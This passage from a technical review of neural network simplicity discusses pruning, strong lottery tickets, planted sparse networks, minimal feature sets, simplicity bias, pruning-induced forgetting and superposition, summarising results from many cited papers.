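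They had predicted that the pruned networks would be the same or nearly the same, but the networks did not obviously converge. Almost all pairs, pruned or not, had a cosine similarity above 0.6, where 1 means that the outputs point in exactly the same direction. The only exception involved a network that had also become worse at its original task. They conclude that either the ridge is harder to travel along than assumed or the argument for shared machinery fails. The results are consistent with both explanations, and the penalty may also have left the networks far from the sparsest ones on the ridge.

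The post raises the objection that a network could contain two skeletons and shift gradually from one to the other. It replies that an optimal network can't contain an unused second skeleton, because using it would lower the loss further. This reply seems wrong when the loss is already zero. For example, B uses both inputs but fits the training data no better than A.

A commenter, Charlie, pressed the objection with a construction that works for networks in general. Suppose a network computes a function g and has idle neurons with outgoing weights of zero. Changing the incoming weights of these neurons affects no output, so one can gradually turn them into a second network, h, that also fits the data. Then one lowers g's outgoing weights while raising h's, so that the output is

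(1 − t)·g + t·h

with t going from 0 to 1. On the training data, g and h both give the correct output, so the mixture does too, and the loss never rises. Charlie grants that training would rarely end at a half-way mixture, but the argument for a shared skeleton covers every point on the ridge, however unlikely. The reply to the comment concedes this: "I think you totally could do this."

The construction requires spare neurons, which are also the reason to expect a single connected ridge. A larger network may therefore be more likely to have a connected ridge but less likely to have only one skeleton.

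### Accurate subnetworks of random networks

An untrained network can also contain a good subnetwork. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) kept the random weights of image classifiers fixed and trained only the mask. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and switches on the highest-scoring weights in each layer, for example the top 30%. A weight's score goes up if switching it on would push the next neuron's input in the direction that lowers the loss. The scores of switched-off weights are updated too, so those weights can be switched back on.

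They tested the method on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes:

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50, trained normally | 69 million | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34, trained normally | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random weights, trained mask | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-101, random weights, trained mask | 13 million | 72.3% |
| ResNet-50, random weights, trained mask | 7.6 million | 68.6% |

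In the three random networks, all weights in a layer have the same magnitude, and only their signs are random. When the weights were drawn from a normal distribution instead, the accuracy of the Wide ResNet-50 subnetwork fell to 68.0%.

Training here changes only the mask. On CIFAR-10, the best subnetworks kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues note that the number of possible masks is largest at about 50%. When they widened the network but kept the same number of weights in the subnetwork, accuracy rose because the algorithm had more weights to choose from.

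The mask makes up nearly the whole description of the Wide ResNet-50 subnetwork. Specifying which 30% of the 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits, while the random weights themselves add almost nothing because a short program can generate them from a seed.

An accurate subnetwork therefore does not prove that the original network was simple, or even that it had learned anything. How far this undermines a measurement depends on how much information the mask can hold. Removing weights in order of size, without retraining, allows only one mask for each number of weights kept. Choosing among those masks takes about 26 bits in a network with 69 million weights, which leaves almost no room for learned information, so the problem has little effect on prunability measured by magnitude pruning. Masks that are trained, or that come from many rounds of pruning and retraining, are more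 suspect. But any mask that keeps very few weights can hold only limited information, since picking 50 weights out of 69 million takes only about 1,100 bits.

Theorists have since proved that such subnetworks exist. Researchers call them strong lottery tickets because they work with untrained weights. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) traces the theory to Malach and colleagues (2020), who proved that pruning a random network with 2ℓ layers and a width of the order of d⁵ℓ² can approximate any feed-forward network with ℓ layers of width d. To approximate a network with five layers of 100 neurons, the random network would need 250 billion neurons per layer, ignoring constant factors.

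*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) showed that a random network needs to be only a logarithmic factor wider than its target. In the same example, with an allowed error of 0.01, this is about 1,000 neurons per layer. The proof approximates each target weight by adding up several random numbers. If the target weight is 0.437, for example, 20 random numbers have about a million subsets, and one of them almost certainly has a sum very close to 0.437. Each extra number doubles the number of subsets, so high precision needs few extra numbers. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) states the result in terms of weights. With high probability, a random network with m weights contains a close approximation of any network with up to about m/log2(1/ε) weights, where ε is the error.

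These proofs don't show that the target network itself could be pruned. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) points out that the subnetwork has about as many weights as the target, or more, and is sparse only compared with the much larger random network. The proofs also gave no guarantee of sparsity until Giroire and Mallmann-Trenn (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, worked out how many random numbers are needed if the subset must have a fixed size.

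Finding a good subnetwork is harder than proving that it exists. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* repeats an observation by Malach and colleagues that pruning a large network to good accuracy is NP-hard in the worst case, so probably no algorithm can always do it in a reasonable time. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of strong tickets as settled and reports that a modified edge-popup algorithm finds them reliably, with about as much computation as ordinary training.

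### Planted sparse networks

Measuring how loose an upper limit pruning gives requires a network whose sparse solution is known in advance. In *Plant 'n' Seek*, Fischer and Burkholz (2021) designed very sparse networks by hand, hid each one in a larger random network, and tested whether pruning methods could recover it.

A sparse network has far fewer weights, so they must be larger to produce outputs of the same size. If it were simply copied into the large network, magnitude pruning would find it immediately. Fischer and Burkholz therefore looked for the random neuron that best matched each planted one, and rescaled the planted weights so that their size didn't stand out.

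The experiments used three tasks: computing a single ReLU, sorting points in a plane into four rings, and tracing a helix in three dimensions. The main experiments used networks with five layers and a width of 100.

The smallest solution for the single ReLU is known exactly. Any path from input to output whose five weights are all positive computes the function up to a constant factor, so five of the roughly 30,000 weights are enough. One random path in 32 has all positive weights, and such a path almost certainly exists even if none is planted.

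No method found a solution of that size. On the ReLU and helix tasks, the best subnetworks kept 10% of the weights after ten rounds of training, pruning and resetting, followed by a final training run. Fischer and Burkholz tested only a few sizes, and the next smaller one was 1%, so the methods' true limit could be anywhere between 1% and 10%. For the single ReLU, that range is 300 to 3,000 weights, which overestimates the five weights needed by a factor of 60 to 600.

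The results on the ring task were better. One method, SynFlow, found a subnetwork that worked after training and was as small as the planted one. But for subnetworks that had to work without training, edge-popup succeeded only when it kept 50% of the weights. Lowering that share gradually let edge-popup succeed at 10%, still well above the planted size. A frequent cause of failure was layer collapse, in which pruning removes a whole layer and so cuts every path from input to output.

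Fischer and Burkholz also tested a realistic network. They pruned VGG-16 to 1% of its weights, trained the remaining weights on CIFAR-10, and planted the resulting ticket in a random VGG-16. Edge-popup failed to find it. They conclude that the limits on sparsity are probably "of algorithmic rather than fundamental nature". The tasks are small and the methods date from 2021, so the exact factors may not carry over to current methods. Planted solutions also don't show what ordinary training finds, because a trained network may use more neurons than it needs, as the networks that learned to multiply three inputs did.

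### What a winning ticket preserves

Bebchuk and Shavit come closest to measuring how much of the old solution survives rewinding. They used networks small enough that they could tell what each neuron detects. Each input is either on or off, and the network should output "yes" if all four inputs in at least one of several groups are on. A feature here is the property that all four inputs in a group are on.

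An extra layer mixes the inputs before they reach the hidden neurons, so the neurons' weights look like noise. If W1 is the matrix of these weights and C0 describes the mixing, the product C1 = W1·C0 gives each neuron's response to each original input. In trained networks, C1 shows clear patterns. Neurons that push the output towards "yes" tend to respond positively to all four inputs of a group, while those that push it towards "no" tend to respond positively to one and negatively to three. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes, and measure a neuron's distance from a code by counting its wrong signs.

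Because of the mixing, removing one weight from W1 changes a neuron's response to many inputs at once. In one run they describe, the full network had an accuracy of 97.8%. Keeping only the largest 25% of the trained W1 weights, without retraining, reduced it to 72.5%. Applying the same mask to the starting weights gave 85.6% before any further training, because the mask had created many codes. After training, this subnetwork reached 96.3%. A quarter of the trained weights was therefore far too few without retraining, but the same number was almost enough after resetting and retraining.

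The retrained subnetwork often detected a group with a different neuron from the one the full network had used. In a separate experiment, Bebchuk and Shavit counted how many of the full network's codes reappeared on the same neuron. They chose the ticket's mask by estimating each weight's effect on the loss:

| Network | Weights in W1 | Accuracy | Original codes on the same neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
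| Full network, 32 neurons | 512 | 77.1% | – |
| Ticket, trained weights kept and trained further | 256 | 79.0% | 61% |
| Ticket, reset to starting weights and retrained | 256 | 76.7% | 53% |
| Random mask | 256 | 73.6% | 20% |
| Full network, 16 neurons | 256 | 70.7% | – |

By this strict count, about half of the original solution survived a complete reset. The share is higher if we also count codes that moved to other neurons, and Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of codes, not particular neurons. But the looser count is weaker evidence that the ticket preserves the original solution. Any network that solves the task has to detect the groups, so a subnetwork trained independently would probably rebuild many of the same codes.

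Some of the strict overlap may also come from the starting weights rather than the full network's training. Among the places where the reset ticket ended up with a code, 69% had at most one wrong sign before retraining began, compared with 55% for the random mask. Over all possible places, the share was 37% for both masks. The ticket's mask had kept the weights that put near-codes in the right places at the start. When Bebchuk and Shavit applied masks from fully trained networks to new random starting weights, the masks lost part of their advantage, as they had in LeNet.

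Masks other than the full network's also worked well. Masks chosen by how close the neurons were to a code sometimes gave higher accuracy while overlapping less with the full network's mask. Bebchuk and Shavit claim these results only for small networks that compute logical formulas and leave open whether tickets in larger networks preserve anything similar.

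## The smallest set of features a network depends on

Bebchuk and Shavit could read features off the weights because their networks were tiny. This is rarely possible in larger networks, but researchers can still test which properties of the input affect the output. In this section, a feature is a property of the input, such as a single number, a pixel or one half of an image. (In the forum posts on the Hessian, "features" meant the derivatives ∂f/∂w.) A network that depends on few features is simple in one sense, regardless of how many weights it has.

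"Depends on" can mean at least three things:

- *Changing the feature changes the output.* To test this, one alters the feature, leaves the rest of the input alone and runs the network again.
- *Knowing the feature fixes the output.* Any two inputs with the same value of the feature give the same output.
- *Training without the feature costs accuracy.* To test this, one removes the feature from the data and trains a new network.

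These meanings give different answers in the two-input example. Changing x2 alters the output of B = (0.5, 0.5) but not that of A = (1, 0). On the training data, where x1 = x2, x2 is enough to predict the output of both, even though A gives it a weight of zero. A network trained with only one of the inputs performs just as well, so by the retraining test neither solution depends on x1 or on x2. Like the retrained size of a pruned network, that test describes the data and the training method more than the network in question.

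### Minimal feature sets

A set of features S suffices for a network on some range of inputs if any two of those inputs that agree on S give the same output. It is minimal if dropping any one feature makes it insufficient. A minimal set need not be the smallest one. If the training data also contained two varying input features x3 and x4 that always add up to x1, then {x3, x4} would be minimal, although {x1} is half the size.

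The minimal sets in the two-input example depend on which inputs we allow:

| Inputs allowed | Minimal sets for A | Minimal sets for B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, where x1 = x2 | {x1} and {x2} | {x1} and {x2} |
| Any pair of numbers | {x1} | {x1, x2} |

If the features can take any combination of values, there is only one minimal set. Suppose that S and T both suffice. We can change everything outside S without affecting the output, and then everything outside T. These two steps can change every feature except those that S and T share, so the shared features suffice. If S and T are both minimal, they must be the same set. The argument fails on the training data because it uses inputs such as (3, 1), which the data don't contain. The ambiguity in the first row of the table comes from the correlation between the inputs.

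A minimal set can also be specific to a single input. A set S is sufficient for an input if fixing the features in S at their values in that input guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. For example, a network might output "yes" if x1 or x2 is on and "no" otherwise. When both are on, {x1} and {x2} are each sufficient, so a single input can have several minimal sets even if the features are uncorrelated. When x1 and x2 are off, both are needed to guarantee the "no".

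In logic, a prime implicant is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees a "yes". Research on formal explanations of classifiers also calls this an "abductive explanation". The shortest formulas in Mingard's thesis consist entirely of prime implicants, because any unnecessary condition would make the formula longer. The number of non-zero first-layer weights in his smallest networks is therefore the sum of the sizes of a collection of prime implicants.

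### Small sets of pixels

An image has far too many pixels to try every combination of values. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use a weaker test that fills in the missing features with their averages. A sufficient input subset of an input x is a minimal set S for which

f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the input with every feature outside S replaced by its average over the data, f is typically the network's confidence in its decision, and τ is a chosen threshold.

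To find such a set, the search repeatedly masks the feature whose removal lowers the confidence least, until every feature is masked. It then restores features in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ. No single feature can be dropped from the result, but a smaller set may exist, so the size found is an upper limit, as with pruning.

Filling in averages generally gives smaller sets than the logical definition does. Suppose x1 and x2 both average zero and the input is (3, 3). At τ = 1, either input suffices for B, because B still outputs 1.5 when the other is set to zero. At τ = 2, B needs both inputs. Under the logical definition, x1 alone doesn't suffice even at τ = 1, because x2 could be −10.

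After finding one set, the method masks it and searches the remaining features for another. In one beer review, it found three separate sets of words, each enough for the network to predict a high aroma rating.

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found very small sets for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, less than 5% of an image's pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024, were enough on average for 99% confidence. On ImageNet, the classifier Inception v3 needed about 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence. For a picture of a pizza, those pixels mostly showed the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they showed sky.

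People could make little of the selected pixels. Four participants looked at CIFAR-10 images reduced to 5% of their pixels and named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people who see full images. The results for the classifier ResNet18 were very different:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
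| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Carter and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns in the dataset, which new networks can learn and people can't see. They call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in such pixels.

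However, the fourth row has another possible explanation. The selected pixels differ from image to image, and the selection depends on which class the original network predicted. As with trained masks over random weights, the positions alone can encode the predicted class, since there are about 2^290 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024 and only ten classes. A new network that inferred the predicted class from the positions would score about as well as the original. The last row is safer evidence because random positions reveal nothing about the class. It shows that even 5% of the pixels contain a good deal of information about the class.

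A small set can be meaningless to a person for several reasons. Fifty scattered pixels show no shape, and the search retains any pixels that keep the network's confidence high, whether or not they belong to the object. An image that is 95% blank is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how it handles whole images. The choice of pixels is also partly arbitrary. When sets found with one ResNet18 were shown to another that had started from different random weights, the second network classified only 25.8% of them correctly.

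Small sets can be meaningful. Carter and colleagues had earlier studied networks that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA, and found that the small sets resembled the known binding patterns more closely than sets from other explanation methods did.

A smaller set doesn't mean a better network, either. The sets for correctly classified images were larger than those for misclassified ones. Averaging several networks increased both the accuracy and the size of the sets. Blanking a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing also made the sets larger. It raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered its accuracy on normal images by one point. As with the majority vote that lowers the LLC, protection against errors makes the network less simple by a plain count.

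### Few features and easy features

A network that depends on few features may still use them in a complicated way. The grokking networks that multiplied three of their 40 inputs depend on only three features, but knowing one or two of them doesn't help predict the answer. A network that checks whether the sum of all 40 inputs is positive depends on every one of them, yet a single neuron can do the calculation.

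*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines how simple a feature is by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. One piece is enough if one class has negative values and the other has positive values, but four are needed if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) instead associates simplicity with coarse, low-frequency patterns in an image.

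"Feature" has no general, rigorous definition, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Many experiments therefore use artificial data in which the researchers decide what the features are. The best-known example is MNIST-CIFAR, which Shah and colleagues built by stacking handwritten digits on top of photographs. One class combines a 0 with a car, and the other combines a 1 with a truck. Either half of the image is enough to tell the classes apart.

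They trained four standard image classifiers on these images and then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digits left the networks doing no better than guessing, while replacing the photographs made no difference. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

The three meanings of dependence lead to different conclusions here too. Changing the photograph doesn't change the output, so by that test the networks depend only on the digit. On the training data, the digit or the photograph alone is enough to determine the output. Training without the digits lowers GoogLeNet's accuracy by less than five percentage points, so by the retraining test the digits matter only a little.

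Later studies found the same preference. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), networks relied mainly on the digits, even after longer training. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) extended the dataset to ten classes and proposed a penalty that makes networks use the photographs as well.

MNIST-CIFAR can't show whether networks tend to use few features or easy ones, because using the digit alone fits both tendencies. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues separates them. Each example had 50 features. One needed only a single cut but was uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%. Each of the other 49 had seven alternating bands and allowed 100% accuracy. The networks used only the easy feature and scored about 95% on new data. Without that feature, the same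 networks learned the banded ones and reached 100%. Using one banded feature instead of the easy one would have increased accuracy without requiring more features, so ease determined which feature the networks used.

### Contained but not used

Researchers often test whether a network contains information about a feature by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from the network's internal activations. Even if the probe succeeds, the network's output may not depend on the feature. In the two-input example, A's output equals x2 on all the training data. A probe could predict x2 perfectly from that output on that data, although changing x2 doesn't affect A.

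Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, applied both kinds of test to MNIST-CIFAR. He trained a small four-layer network and analysed its weight matrices by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one pattern in the layer's input, and its singular value gives its strength. In the first layer of the ordinary network, the two strongest patterns detected digits and had little signal in the half of the input that contains the photograph.

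Yunis then trained new networks on the same data in successive rounds. After each round, he took the strongest patterns in every weight matrix, typically three, and prevented all later networks from using them. The training error stayed near zero in every round, so many solutions using different patterns can fit the data. In early rounds, swapping the digits of the two classes made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the photographs changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 70% of the images, which shows that these networks depended on the photographs. They also made more mistakes on ordinary new images.

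The difference was much smaller when measured with probes. Yunis trained the probes to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks at a time. They were 65.1% accurate for networks from early rounds and 69.3% accurate for networks from late rounds (guessing would give 50%). The 4.2-point gap is barely larger than the 3.9-point uncertainty he reports for the late networks. He warns that both accuracies are probably too high, because the probe is nearly as large as the network being probed.

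Some of the information about photographs in the early networks thus had no effect on their answers. This is not very surprising, since even a layer of random weights passes on much of the information in its input. Counting the features that a probe can find would therefore make almost any network look complex. If simplicity means depending on few features, testing for it requires changing the features and observing how the output changes.

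### How the amount of data changes the choice

Which features a network uses also depends on the number of training examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this with a two-part code. They suppose that a learner with N examples picks the model p that minimises

L(p) + N·D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. D(p) is the average number of extra bits the model uses to encode each label, compared with a model that knows the true probabilities. This is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the inputs. The description length is fixed, while the total number of extra bits grows with the number of examples. The Bayesian formula behind the LLC involves a similar trade-off, but its penalty for complexity grows slowly with the number of examples.

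Suppose one model takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, and another takes 600 bits and wastes 0.1. For N examples, the totals are 100 + 0.5N and 600 + 0.1N, which are equal at N = 500/0.4 = 1,250. The first model has the lower total with 1,000 examples (600 bits versus 700), and the second has the lower total with 2,000 (800 bits versus 1,100). If the two models rely on different features, the learner should switch features at 1,250 examples.

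To test the theory, Marty and colleagues made images with three features. The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digit's shape is the feature that determines the answer, although the researchers can make it less reliable by flipping some labels.

Each image shows a digit coloured red or green and belongs to one of two groups, called environments. The link between colour and label in one environment is reversed in the other, so colour is a useful shortcut only if one environment is more common.

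The third feature is a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge. Each environment has its own collection of patterns, so the watermark identifies the environment, but it doesn't predict the label on its own. The watermark and the colour together determine the label exactly. To use the watermark, a network has to memorise every pattern, so a larger collection makes it harder to learn.

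They examined two settings closely:

| | Shortcut setting | Watermark setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the two environments | 25% and 75% | 50% and 50% |
| Labels flipped | none | 15% |
| Watermark patterns per environment | no watermark | 50 |
| Best accuracy from colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Best accuracy from shape alone | 100% | 85% |
| Best accuracy from colour and watermark | – | 100% |
| Predicted choice as N grows | colour, then shape | shape, then colour and watermark |

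In the shortcut setting, a model that uses only colour wastes about 0.81 bits per label, while one that reads every digit correctly wastes none. In the watermark setting, the best model that uses only shape wastes about 0.61 bits per label. The learner eventually uses two features instead of one because the pair predicts the label better.

To predict where the switches happen, the researchers need a value for L(p). They measure it by how quickly a network learns. For each feature, they shuffle the others so that only that feature is useful, train networks on more and more examples, and add up the extra bits that the early networks spend on new labels:

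L(p_N) ≈ Σ [log2 p_N(y_i | x_i) − log2 p_i(y_i | x_i)]

Here p_i is the network trained on the examples before the i-th, and p_N is the final network. A feature that takes few examples to learn has low complexity. The theory also allows for half-learned features, which are less complex but more wasteful.

They then trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers on all the features at once, using different numbers of examples (N). To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. A switch is the value of N at which the drop for one feature overtakes the drop for another.

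The networks switched features in the predicted order and close to the predicted values of N, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and measured switch points across all configurations. When the researchers made colour less reliable in the shortcut setting, the networks moved to shape earlier. When they made shape less reliable in the watermark setting, the networks moved to the watermark earlier, and a larger collection of patterns delayed this move. The switches were gradual rather than abrupt as predicted, and the networks may have used both features near a switch.

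Both sides of the comparison come from training neural networks, which makes the close match less surprising. L(p) measures how easily these networks learn each feature in isolation, and the experiment shows that this predicts which feature a network relies on when several are available. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the learned solutions have short descriptions in any code chosen independently of the learner. The evidence also comes from one small architecture and one artificial task, and the theory assumes that competing models use entirely separate features, although Marty and colleagues acknowledge that features in real data overlap and interact.

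If the theory holds more widely, training on more data can make a network less reliable. In the watermark setting, networks trained on a moderate number of examples used the digit's shape, which would still work in a new environment, but with more examples they came to rely on watermarks, which would stop working there.

The theory could also explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues relied on a feature with only 95% accuracy. That feature gives no information about the labels of 10% of the examples, so using it adds only 0.1 bits per example. Suppose a banded feature takes 3,000 more bits to describe. With 10,000 examples, switching to it would save 1,000 bits but add 3,000, so the networks would keep the simpler feature, even if the same 10,000 examples are enough to learn the bands when nothing easier is available. The switch would come at 30,000 examples, which one could test by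 training the same networks on more data.

More data of the same kind would make no difference on MNIST-CIFAR. The digit already predicts the label perfectly, so a model that uses the photograph instead needs a longer description and can never predict better. Similarly, the choice between A and B in the two-input example depends only on the description length of the weights, however large N becomes.

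## What pruned subnetworks show about features and mechanisms

If pruning isolates the part of a network that matters, the remaining weights should encode the features the network needs, and the deleted weights should encode the rest. This is easiest to check for images and games, where one can see which inputs are still connected. Here, "feature" again means a property of the input, but from the discussion of superposition onwards it means a quantity the network computes internally.

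### Which inputs stay connected

In a fully connected network, every first-layer neuron receives every pixel. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, connects each neuron to a small patch and applies the same weights across the whole image. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, tested whether pruning makes a fully connected network more like a convolutional one. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 1.3 million small photographs in 1,000 classes, then pruned it with the winning-ticket procedure, removing 30% of each layer's remaining weights per round.

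Accuracy rose from under 9% to over 12% by the time pruning had removed 99% of the weights. First-layer neurons then kept an average of about 31 of their 3,072 inputs, but some kept far more, and deleting those neurons did the most damage. Pixels connected to the same neuron were mostly close together. The neurons with the most remaining inputs had often kept connections to lines or patches of pixels, with positive weights next to negative ones, so they respond to edges, much like neurons in a convolutional network. Similar patterns appeared at different places in the image, although nothing forces neurons in a fully connected network to share weights.

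This structure depends on the labels as well as the photographs. Pellegrini and Biroli merged the 1,000 classes into 10, either by meaning ("dog", "device") or arbitrarily, by class number. The network reached 36% accuracy on the meaningful classes and 13% on the arbitrary ones. Pruning improved accuracy only for the meaningful classes. With the arbitrary classes, the surviving connections looked random, as they did when the network was trained on only a few percent of the images. Pellegrini and Biroli think that random fluctuations in the weights then obscure the useful signal. If so, the surviving connections reveal features only when the network has learned its task reasonably well.

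Each round of this procedure trains a new solution, so the final connections might be poor evidence about the original network. *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (Redman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares iterative pruning with pruning a trained network to the same size in a single cut. The single cut left connections that were noisier and less local than those left by iterative pruning, but much more local than random ones. The original network therefore already had some of this local structure, and repeated pruning sharpened it.

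Redman and colleagues traced the local connections to edges in the photographs. Edges create dependencies among groups of three or more pixels that don't follow from the correlations between pairs. The researchers made a copy of the dataset with the same averages and pairwise correlations but no higher-order dependencies. Its images had no sharp edges, and a network trained on them had no local structure after pruning.

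They also measured the total input λ that each first-layer neuron receives, and calculated its kurtosis,

E[(λ − λ̄)⁴] / (E[(λ − λ̄)²])²

where λ̄ is the average of λ. The kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if λ is usually close to its average but occasionally far from it, as one would expect of an edge detector. It rose in almost every round of iterative pruning and rose less with a single cut, while random pruning had no such effect. To see what individual weights contribute, they removed one weight at a time and recalculated the kurtosis. On average, removing a weight that was due to go in the next round moved the distribution further from normal, and removing one that would survive longer moved it closer. Redman and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which each round strengthens the response to edges, which makes the next round's cuts more local.

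This is good evidence that edges matter, but the loop is less certain. Pruning depends on the size of the weights after training, but the effect on kurtosis was not strongly related to a weight's size, so it is unclear why the two should agree. The edgeless images may also be harder to learn from, and Pellegrini and Biroli found that poor learning is enough to remove the local structure.

Games offer a clearer test because the rules determine which inputs matter. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) pruned networks that had learned to play simple games by trial and error. In one game, the player collects coins on a grid while avoiding poison and two patrolling enemies. The network receives 1,200 numbers that describe the grid. Pruning completely disconnected some of these inputs, including those for squares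 that the enemies can never reach. An unpruned network trained on only the remaining inputs learned just as quickly.

An input for an unreachable square is always zero, so its irrelevance is easy to detect. The results for other games are more impressive. In Space Invaders, pruning removed all information about enemy bullets more than one step away, which the player doesn't need yet. In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, the inputs for the slowest car lost the most connections, and only the squares the player needs to react in time remained.

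Two findings by Vischer and colleagues limit what can be inferred from a subnetwork's size. Networks trained to imitate an expert player could lose more weights before their performance dropped than networks that learned the same games by trial and error, so the number of weights needed after retraining depends partly on how a network learns. The starting weights also matter. Vischer and colleagues ranked the weights from all layers together when pruning. Unless they rescaled the starting weights, pruning could cut some layers much more heavily than others and leave irrelevant inputs connected. An input that is always zero gives its weights no gradient, so without weight decay they keep their starting values. Whether they survive pruning then depends on how large those values are compared with the weights in other layers.

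*Neural Network Pruning by Gradient Descent* (2023) describes a test on artificial data built so that some inputs affected one label, some several, and some none. The paths left after pruning matched this design, and inputs with interchangeable roles had matching connections. Pruning can therefore recover the relevant inputs when the data determine them unambiguously, which the data in the two-input example did not.

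### What average accuracy hides

A pruned network can keep nearly all its accuracy and still lose features that only a few examples need. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such losses in image classifiers. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, removing weights gradually during training, and compared them with 30 unpruned networks. They flagged an image if the most common prediction of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned ones. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images:

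| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The third column counts classes that did better or worse than the change in overall accuracy would suggest. The average loss was much larger than the average gain, so the damage was concentrated in relatively few classes.

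The flagged images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly. In a human study, 85 participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the flagged images, compared with 9% of the others. They also said that 59% of the flagged images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others. Some of the disagreement therefore concerns images with no single right answer.

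Pruning may not account for all of the flagged images. Hooker and colleagues still flagged 2,019 images when they stored the weights as 16-bit numbers, which barely changes the weights and left accuracy at 76.65%. Two groups of 30 separately trained networks probably disagree on about that many images anyway, so the number flagged at 30% or 50% pruning is weak evidence of forgetting. The number at 90% is more than twice as high, which is harder to dismiss.

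Later researchers disagree about whether rarity is the cause. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) attributes the uneven damage to differences between groups in gradient size and distance from the decision boundary. In language models, *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) found flagged texts in nearly all classes, common or rare, and these texts tended to be longer and more complex than the rest. The study covered eight pruning methods and two architectures, BERT and an older recurrent network.

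Rarity did matter in medical images. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In the X-ray collection, the most common label has 507 times as many training images as the rarest. Performance on rare conditions generally declined earlier and more severely under all four pruning methods, including random deletion. The researchers also examined explanations of which parts of an image influenced the prediction. These explanations became unreliable under heavy pruning, mainly because the gradients that distinguish one class from another collapsed. The feature activations did not disappear, so a feature can survive in a pruned network without affecting the answer as it used to.

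The pruning method can also cause uneven damage. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) finds that, in small networks that detect computer network intrusions, most of the uneven damage came from pruning each layer separately, which is avoidable. A smaller part seems to be intrinsic to pruning. The result may not carry over to large image classifiers, whose first layer has thousands of weights and usually stays unpruned.

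This matters for prunability because it limits only the rise in average loss. Suppose the training loss is 0.20 and is allowed to rise to 0.22, and one class makes up 0.1% of the examples. Pruning could raise the loss on that class by 10, which divides the probability of the right answer by about 22,000, and the average would rise by only 0.01. The features that only this class needs would therefore count as superfluous, although they would be necessary if the loss on each class were limited separately.

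### More features than neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons. This is called superposition, an idea that Gao and colleagues credit to Elhage and colleagues (2022).

Three features fit into two neurons if their patterns point in three directions, 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

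The next layer reads off each feature by taking the dot product of the activity with that feature's direction and applying ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the network recovers all three values exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the network recovers 0.5 for each instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together.

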